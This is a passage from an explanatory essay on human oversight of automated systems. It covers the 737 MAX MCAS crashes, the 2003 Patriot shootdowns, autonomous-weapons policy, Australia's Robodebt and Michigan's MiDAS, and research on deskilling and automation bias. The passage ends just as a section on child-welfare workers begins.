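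Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack vane reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the automated system MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds once the flaps were in. The pilots raised it with the trim switches on their control wheels, which move the stabiliser electrically, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. After a short period with the flaps out, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

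Shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, its left vane began to read 59 degrees higher than its right one. MCAS again pushed the nose down repeatedly, and all 157 people on board died.

The pilots' corrections were part of a feedback loop. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from the KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, explains that using the trim switches reset MCAS, which could then act again after five seconds. If MCAS moved the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, for example, and the pilots moved it back by only 2, each round would leave it another half a degree out of place. Near the end of the Lion Air flight, the first officer pulled on the control column with 103 pounds of force but could not keep the aircraft level.

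Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), that version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick. The first design for the MAX could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speeds. Three months earlier, a Boeing engineer had asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble. Colleagues discussed faulty readings again in June 2016 and concluded that no redesign was necessary.

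### How long did the designers give the pilots?

Boeing relied on pilots to counter a faulty MCAS by correcting the tail with the trim switches or turning off the tail's motor with two cutout switches. In theory, this put the pilots on the loop, if they could act in time.

The KNKT found that Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming a response within three seconds. The House committee's staff give the figure as four. The difference probably comes from the starting point, because the guidance allows at least one second for a pilot to recognise a failure and three more to react. Investigators found a much wider range:

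| Pilots | Response to MCAS, or to a simulation of it |
|---|---|
| One Boeing test pilot, 2012 | About 4 seconds, with help from a colleague |
| Another Boeing test pilot, 2012 | More than 10 seconds, which he judged "catastrophic" |
| Lion Air crew on the aircraft's previous flight | Pulled back within 3 seconds, but needed 3 minutes 40 seconds to understand the problem |
| Lion Air flight 610 | Pulled back within 2 seconds and used the trim switches after about 10; never identified the problem |
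| Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 | Used the trim switches about 12 seconds after MCAS first acted; later used the cutout switches |

The Lion Air crews' first reactions were as fast as Boeing had assumed. They felt the nose drop and pulled back, as pilots would in most situations. But Boeing was wrong to expect that they would also fully reverse the stabiliser's movement, or quickly recognise that it was moving by itself and turn off the motor.

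The faulty vane made this much harder. Other systems also used its reading, so the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without setting off these other alarms. The crew of flight 610 also did not know about MCAS beforehand. An international panel of regulators, which the House committee's staff cite, found no studies to support the response times in the FAA's guidance.

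Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed, without testing, that pilots would cope. At that rating, the rules didn't require the detailed failure analysis that could have revealed that MCAS relied on one vane.

In Boeing's defence, one of the three crews did cope, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit who warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain then used the cutout switches, and the crew trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. But the captain did not mention the runaway stabiliser or the switches in his report to the engineers, and the same aircraft crashed the next day.

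The Ethiopian crew also used the switches to turn off the motor, but by then the stabiliser was badly out of position and stayed there, so the pilots had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder shows two short movements of the electric trim, which suggests that someone had turned the motor back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down a final time. Designers who rely on a stop switch need to consider what state it will leave the machine in, because it doesn't undo earlier actions.

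The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, which criticizes Boeing harshly. But it relies heavily on Boeing's own emails, and the KNKT and the NTSB reached similar conclusions about the sensor and the pilots. The FAA let the MAX fly again in the United States in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both vanes and to act only once each time the angle became too high.

### The Patriot shootings

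The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. People took part in the decision to fire on the night of 22 March 2003, when a US Army Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer classified objects by how they flew and whether they answered an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. As the Tornado descended towards its base, its path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile heading straight at them.

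The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, said they had less than a minute and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Central Command called the operators newly trained, while the British inquiry said they were fully trained but had practised on generic threats and had not learned to recognise false alarms.

The crew did make a check, but almost everything that could have shown the mistake was missing:

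- The Tornado didn't answer the encrypted IFF challenge. Its equipment had probably lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning of this.
- The battery couldn't use a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft carried, because nobody had loaded the codes.
- The battery had no data link to headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

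The operators could also have waited. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its path changed. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waits when the missile is real may die. The operators followed their rules of engagement when they fired.

The operators were in the loop, but their approval added little because their information came from the machine whose judgement they were supposed to check. The computer had counted the Tornado's failure to reply as evidence that it was hostile, and when the operators challenged the aircraft again, it still did not reply. A link to another radar or a working line to headquarters would have helped more than a second person at the same screen. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer, may have contributed, but even a sceptical operator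 would have had little other evidence to check that answer against.

The Tornado was one of two coalition aircraft that Patriots shot down within two weeks. The other was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Nathan White, died while returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, describes this second shootdown in his book *Army of None* (2018). The Patriot system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew had not realised that the system would fire without a further decision from them.

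Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles in that war. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. If a system misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong almost a third of the time.

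### Could machines start a war before leaders could stop it?

In all these cases, the machines belonged to people who wanted the same outcome. Scharre worries more about weapons on opposing sides. He argues that a country that fears being too slow will let its weapons respond by themselves, and that its rivals will do the same. Their programs would react to one another in ways that neither side had tested, because each keeps its software secret. A small clash could grow before any leader understood it. Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010.

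In an invented example, one navy programs its drones to approach and identify unknown vessels. Another programs its ships to aim their radar at anything within five kilometres. The drones treat a radar lock as an attack and fire. Each rule is defensible alone, as the two booksellers' rules were, but together they would start a battle when the drones tried to identify a ship.

A milder version occurred among allies in 2003. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose warning system alerted the pilot. He fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery and destroyed its radar, but nobody was hurt. The pilot decided to fire, but he was responding to one machine's warning about another. The exchange ended there because both sides soon learned that they were allies, and opponents would not have that reason to stop.

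There is good reason to doubt the comparison with markets, because weapons take time to reach their targets and they run out, whereas a trade takes microseconds and costs almost nothing to repeat. A missile flying at one kilometre a second needs 50 seconds to cover 50 kilometres, and a ship that has fired all its missiles has to return to port. Leaders would often have minutes or hours between rounds. This objection is strong for ships and aircraft but weak for cyberattacks, which programs can launch and answer at the speed of trades.

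Armed forces also have more reason than traders to avoid surprises. A trading firm may accept a small risk of a large loss in return for regular profits, but few commanders would accept a small risk of an unwanted war. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has argued that militaries have strong incentives not to field weapons they can't rely on. These incentives didn't prevent the Patriot shootings, however, and they weaken when a country thinks its rival is about to gain an advantage.

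A clash also need not become a war. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but then called it off. This is reassuring about leaders who have time to decide, but it is little evidence about a system that retaliates without their approval. Scharre's main recommendation is to keep a person involved between one round of retaliation and the next.

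The market comparison understates the danger in one respect. In 2010 an exchange could halt everyone's trading at once, and officials later cancelled the most absurd trades. No similar authority can make two enemies stop fighting, and the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

There is little direct evidence because no such war has happened. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. One game can show that such escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is.

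### What the American directive requires

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Scharre led the group that drafted the original. The 2023 version uses these categories:

- A **semi-autonomous** weapon engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An **autonomous** weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
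- An **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

The directive does not ban any of these. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials say the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement need not mean controlling each shot. A commander who understands a weapon and decides where and when to switch it on may satisfy the rule while over the loop. This resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that people can exercise control in advance, though the directive doesn't adopt their conditions.

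More specific provisions require developers to test weapons under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. This would limit a flash war, as long as the weapon could detect when it had left those bounds. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

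One exception covers supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles with people in them against very fast or very large attacks. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify. The exception is understandable because human approval takes too long during these attacks, but they also give an operator the least time to catch an error.

### What governments have agreed

A directive binds only the country that issues it, but a flash war involves at least two sides. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US and Chinese governments' accounts of a broader conversation two years later are hard to reconcile.

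Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026), Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI", November 2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that commitment.

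Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, the word "involved" could describe either the Patriot crew that approved the shot at the Tornado or a commander who switched on a weapon the day before. Neither government has publicly said which actions a person must approve, or how the other government could check that a person had approved them.

At the United Nations, most governments want firmer rules. Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a treaty that would ban weapons that operate without human control or oversight and can't comply with the laws of war, and would regulate other autonomous weapons. He set 2026 as the target for concluding it. In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution supporting further work towards an agreement, with more than 150 states in favour. Russia and the United States voted against it, though the United States had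 supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

Experts negotiate the details by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Their 2025 draft text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the word the Americans prefer, with "control", the word many other countries want. It leaves open whether a person must be able to stop an attack once it has begun.

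## What happened when government computers acted on each other's records?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to check a machine's output, but an official who suspects that someone received too much unemployment benefit three years ago can take weeks to investigate without making anything worse. Yet in Australia and the US state of Michigan, computers compared sets of official records and issued demands for money to people whose cases no official had examined. Review costs money, and in Australia most of the savings that ministers expected depended on skipping it.

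### How Robodebt worked

Australians on benefits declare their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. Their employers report wages to the tax office, often as one sum for the whole year. The welfare agency had compared the two sets of records for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year its officers selected about 20,000 files with the largest differences that were most likely to involve a real overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if the difference remained, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

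A scheme that became known as Robodebt replaced most of this work between July 2015 and November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under the retired judge Catherine Holmes, later investigated it. The overview of the commission's findings, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes these steps:

1. The tax office sent the welfare agency the wages that employers had reported.
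2. A program compared them with what each person had declared.
3. If the figures differed, the agency wrote to the person and told her to explain the difference online.
4. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain it or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the program divided the wages evenly among the fortnights in the period.
5. Wherever this average was more than she could earn without losing benefit, the program recorded an overpayment. The agency then demanded the money, with a possible 10% penalty.

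The agency could deduct the debt from her current benefits, send debt collectors or take her tax refund through the tax office, where the process had begun.

### A debt made by division

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for casual workers. An expert who reported to the commission explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it is particularly unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

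Suppose a student works for the first ten fortnights of the tax year, earns $1,300 in each and claims no benefit. (The figures and benefit rules here are invented.) She then studies for the other sixteen fortnights, truthfully declares no income and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The rules let her earn up to $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and cut her benefit by 50 cents for each dollar above that. Her employer reports $13,000 for the whole year.

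averaged income = $13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 a fortnight

supposed overpayment = 16 × 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $3,200

Including the penalty, the agency demands $3,520 from someone who owes nothing. If her employer had reported which ten fortnights she worked, the program would have assigned all her wages to those fortnights and found no debt.

In this example, her yearly total at the tax office and her fortnightly figures at the welfare agency are both accurate. The error comes from using the yearly total to answer a question about a single fortnight, so an inspector who checked either database for mistakes would find none.

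### The checks that disappeared

The first round covered 866,857 possible overpayments. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed about 43 years to review them. By late 2016 the agency was sending 20,000 letters a week. The government expected the wider package to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, mostly through this measure. Those savings depended on staff not handling most cases. The commission found that officials had deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so people would have to respond online.

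This left the recipient as the main check on her own debt. She was nominally on the loop, since she could stop the debt by disproving it. But the agency had good evidence that most people would do nothing, because only about 40% had made contact in its 2015 pilots. Some letters went to old addresses, because the agency was asking about earnings from up to five years earlier. Its website had told people to keep payslips for six months, and some employers who might have provided copies had closed.

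People who replied could still make a mistake. The letter asked them to confirm their employer's name and their pay, and many did so because the yearly figure was correct. Nobody warned them that the program would then average it across fortnights. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. Many of them would be on record as having confirmed the information, though they had confirmed only their pay for the year, not their pay in any fortnight.

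*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the commission's conclusion that there was "no meaningful human intervention" when the online system calculated debts and notified people of them. It also points out that the program was simple compared with modern machine learning, so its errors were entirely predictable. The calculation in the student's case was simple enough to do by hand.

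### Five years of warnings

Several people did notice the problem:

| Date | Warning | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the department responsible for benefits policy advised that averaging might conflict with the law | Officials left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal, which said that no new law was necessary |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, told a minister that averaging was producing false debts | Ministers defended the scheme and maintained that nothing had changed |
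| From 2017 | Members of a tribunal that reviews official decisions set aside debts because averaging could not prove them | The agency corrected those cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said that the law did not permit averaging | Officials neither finalised the advice nor acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence | In November the government stopped raising debts on this basis alone |

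The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an official watchdog, investigated in 2017 but did not stop the scheme either. He examined the program's rules and was satisfied that it calculated debts accurately from the information available. Officials had given him a false account of their legal advice, and his report did not question whether the law allowed averaging. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound.

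The tribunal's decisions show another weakness of correcting errors one at a time. Each successful appeal removed one debt but left in place the rule that had produced it. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so the next person to appeal could not easily learn that others had won.

### What it cost

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more for about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each. The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them and later promised to refund it. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme.

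The report estimated that the scheme cost $971 million to run and unwind and saved $406 million, a net loss of $565 million. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese read these estimates to reporters on the day the report came out, according to the transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

Compensating people has taken much longer than issuing the debts did. The court approved a first settlement of $112 million in 2021 and a second, worth up to $548.5 million, on 23 June 2026. The second includes $475 million for compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. People whose money the government wrongly took can choose a fixed payment of $1,750, and some others can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed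 them. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. In October, Services Australia expected the fixed payments to end in March 2027 and the individually assessed ones to start in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

### MiDAS and the inference of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) summarises an early appeal ruling in which the court took the claimants' account as true because there had been no trial. According to the claimants, the program cross-checked claims against other records and spread people's income over time, much as Robodebt did. American employers generally report wages to the state by the quarter, but unemployment benefits are determined week by week. If a woman earned $5,200 in the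 first four weeks of a quarter and then lost her job, spreading that income evenly would give her $400 in each of the thirteen weeks, so she would appear to have worked during the nine weeks she was unemployed.

Robodebt's debts implied that people had been careless or dishonest, but MiDAS made formal findings of fraud. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which wage records can't establish. The program sent a multiple-choice questionnaire that didn't explain why the person was under suspicion, then applied fixed sequences of if-then rules called logic trees. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), these rules led to a finding of fraud if the claimant chose certain answers or failed to return the form. They therefore couldn't distinguish a cheat from someone who missed the form because she had found a job, moved house and stopped checking her agency account.

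Michigan added a penalty of four times the disputed sum, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a demand for $5,000, which the state could collect from wages and tax refunds.

People worked at several points later in this chain, but few of them could correct it. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* records testimony from the head of a collection unit that her team had no part in deciding who had committed fraud. She also had no power to stop a collection. When claimants rang to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its freephone numbers.

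Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in less than two years. The state re-examined some of them and found that 93% of those were wrong. The error rate may have been lower among the cases not yet reviewed, but a process that is wrong nine times out of ten in any large group of cases is not reliable evidence of fraud.

The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off the automatic findings in August 2015, after staff told her the program was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had earlier advised against the logic trees and that nobody had acted on his advice. In September a federal official told Moffet-Massey that an automated system is not allowed to decide that someone has committed fraud. She replied that her staff had searched the regulations and found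 no such limit.

In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, as Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency had first estimated that automatic findings affected more than 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), but the Michigan Supreme Court had limited who could claim. Two officials, Moffet-Massey and Geskey, won a separate federal case. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) held that the four remaining claimants had been offered several protections before losing any benefits, and that these procedures did not violate clearly established law. The ruling concerned only how those four people were treated and whether the two officials were liable, so it does not affect the 93% figure.

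### Why Danish tax returns cause less trouble

Governments can also match records without such results. In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds send figures to the tax authority, which uses them to fill in most people's tax returns. Taxpayers can see their returns online in March and usually have until 1 May to correct them. If they do nothing, the figures stand. Danes have had prefilled returns since the late 1980s.

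Silence therefore has the same effect in Denmark as it had under Robodebt, and no official approves the ordinary return. The differences lie elsewhere:

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Danish tax return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the records answer the legal question? | No, they give yearly pay for a fortnightly test | Often not, and they can't show an intention to deceive | Mostly, since they give yearly pay for a yearly tax |
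| Who confirms the result? | The recipient, if the letter reaches her | Nobody, for the automatic findings | The taxpayer, who expects the return every spring |
| Who must prove an error? | The recipient, sometimes with payslips five years old | The claimant, who may not know the reason for the finding | The taxpayer, for the year just ended |
| How easily can she reverse it? | By finding old records or appealing | By appealing, sometimes after the state has taken money | Online before the deadline, and on request for about three years afterwards |

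How well the records are matched probably matters most, because it determines how many errors the other safeguards have to catch. Danish taxpayers must also point out mistakes themselves, so the burden of proof alone can't explain the difference. Their burden is lighter, though, because the tax year is recent and employers can correct wrong wages at the source.

The comparison makes Denmark look slightly better than it should, because an employee with one steady job is an easy case for any computer, whereas people on benefits tend to have irregular work. Danish returns are also less complete for the self-employed, and a commuter who forgets to claim a travel deduction pays too much tax. In 2015 Denmark shut down EFI, an automated debt collection system that had collected some debts unlawfully. Since the same country ran that data exchange badly, a careful civil service is not enough to explain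 the success of the tax return.

### Decisions made before the first letter

The decisions that most affected Robodebt's results came months before the program started. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed a document stating that the plan would need new legislation. By early March the proposal for Cabinet said it would not. In passages quoted by the Federal Court of Australia, the commission found that Morrison "chose not to inquire" about the reversal and allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

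How much officials knew is still in dispute. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) found little to indicate that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and favoured a "stuff-up" as the explanation. The commission's documents later supported a claim that some officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. The judge in 2026 thought that claim was stronger for the years from 2017, but the parties settled, so it was not tested at trial.

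Ministers were over the loop, but they had set savings as the goal, and a false debt counted towards it until somebody disproved it. The owner of a pricing program that has stopped competing has much the same difficulty, because she sees only that her profits have risen.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's view that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm". This is right about the officers who used to investigate, but in 2015, before the online system opened, staff who ran a manual version of the scheme also relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt when a person didn't respond. An officer who followed that rule would have sent our student the same false demand, though more slowly.

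The earlier officers were useful because they could get pay records from an employer and drop a case that the records didn't support. A reviewer without those powers would have added little more than a signature, even if she had done well in experiments on catching machines' errors.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations, and several concern the period before a system starts. It recommended that agencies publish the rules their programs follow, so that independent experts can examine them, and that a public body have the power to audit automated decisions. European law goes further by restricting some decisions that a computer makes alone. The commission also recommended that Cabinet receive, with each proposal, any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. This recommendation would probably have made the most difference to Robodebt, because lawyers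 had found the flaw in 2014 but the proposal that ministers approved didn't mention it.

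## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Reviewers can correct a machine's error only if they notice it, even when they have the powers that Australian officers had before Robodebt. In one experiment, students missed about 40% of the events that their warning system failed to report. But child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania made good decisions in many cases where a software fault gave them the wrong risk score.

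### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why checking a machine is harder than it sounds. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a job because they think people are slow and unreliable, then leave people whatever they couldn't automate. The operator is left to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

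Taking over from the machine requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator changes a process with a few movements and the output settles smoothly at its new level, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and makes the output swing. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. She will also probably take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest.

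An operator's knowledge of the plant fades in the same way. Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never get that experience. Even an expert needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time to prepare.

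Research on vigilance has shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a pump is wearing out, the controller may run it faster to keep the pressure normal until the pump reaches its top speed.

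Bainbridge thought that part of the human monitor's task was impossible. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the monitor can't check its decisions as they happen. The monitor can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, even though the designers chose the computer because they didn't think human judgement was good enough.

She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. When a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should work at a pace and by a method the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. She also suspected that the most successful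 systems would need the most money for training, because their operators would get the least practice.

The paper is an argument that draws on other people's experiments. It explains why skills should fade, but not how quickly or by how much.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

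The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Chance is unlikely to explain this fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal changes, wider trends or other differences between patients could still explain it. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a modest loss.

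A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
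|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after doctors stop using AI.

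Other explanations are less reassuring. AI didn't improve the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but an average of about 17 months passed between their first and last stages. They would normally have improved in that time, which could conceal a loss of skill.

A temporary loss would still matter for oversight, since a reviewer has to check the machine during the period when she is using it.

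### Following a machine that is wrong

A person who hasn't lost the skill to spot an error may still miss it because she expects the machine to report it and doesn't look. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by giving people a simulated flight task with or without an automatic aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

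Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid missed six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. These are the average numbers of correct responses:

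| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| The aid was right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| The aid missed the event (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| The aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without the aid found the last six events easy because they never received the wrong instructions. The students with the aid followed about two thirds of those instructions, although a glance at an instrument they knew to be accurate would have shown them the mistake.

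The article's abstract says that people without the aid did better. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but the students with the aid did better overall. It raised their success rate by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the aid would stop being useful when its error rate, e, satisfied:

13 × (1 − e) = 52 × e

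The solution is e = 0.2, or one event in five. This figure assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. In an aircraft, where one missed warning can do more harm than many small mistakes, the aid would have to be much more reliable.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding a second person to watch the screen made no difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction or telling students in training that they must verify each one. Students whose training explained how people over-rely on such aids obeyed, on average, 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. None of the remedies reduced the number of missed events, perhaps because people have nothing to question when the machine gives no instruction.

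The participants were students with little at stake, and professionals might be more careful. But the results count against rules that only add another reviewer or remind reviewers to check.

### When a correction makes things worse

A reviewer can also overrule a machine that is right. In a yes-or-no decision, review reduces the total number of errors only if:

machine's errors × share she catches > machine's correct answers × share she wrongly overturns

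Suppose that a reviewer catches 60% of a program's errors and wrongly overturns 4% of its correct answers. (These figures are invented.) The effect on 1,000 cases depends on how good the program is:

| Program's errors | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 10 | 6 | about 40 | about 44 |

The same reviewer nearly halves the weakest program's errors but more than quadruples the best program's. As programs improve, she has to overrule them more selectively, even though she sees fewer mistakes to learn from.

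In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict the behaviour of criminal defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computer's risk score. Participants who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score alone did, and were poor at judging their own accuracy or the computer's. Using the scores also tended to raise their estimates of risk for black defendants and lower them for white defendants. The participants weren't judges, so the experiment is better evidence about how people use scores than about what happens in court.

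In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people and AI together performed worse than whichever was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect. The combination did worse than the better of the two when making decisions, but tended to do better when creating something, such as a text. It tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

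Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) infer in *Humanwashing* that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, but that doesn't necessarily follow. Suppose people are right 75% of the time, an AI 70%, and the two together 80%. If a new model is right 90% of the time and people using it reach 85%, they do worse than the AI alone but make fewer mistakes than before. The meta-analysis also found that people usually did better with AI than without it. Its results are therefore a reason not to assume that a reviewer improves a good system, but they aren't a reason to avoid giving people AI.

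### Child-welfare workers who overrode faulty scores

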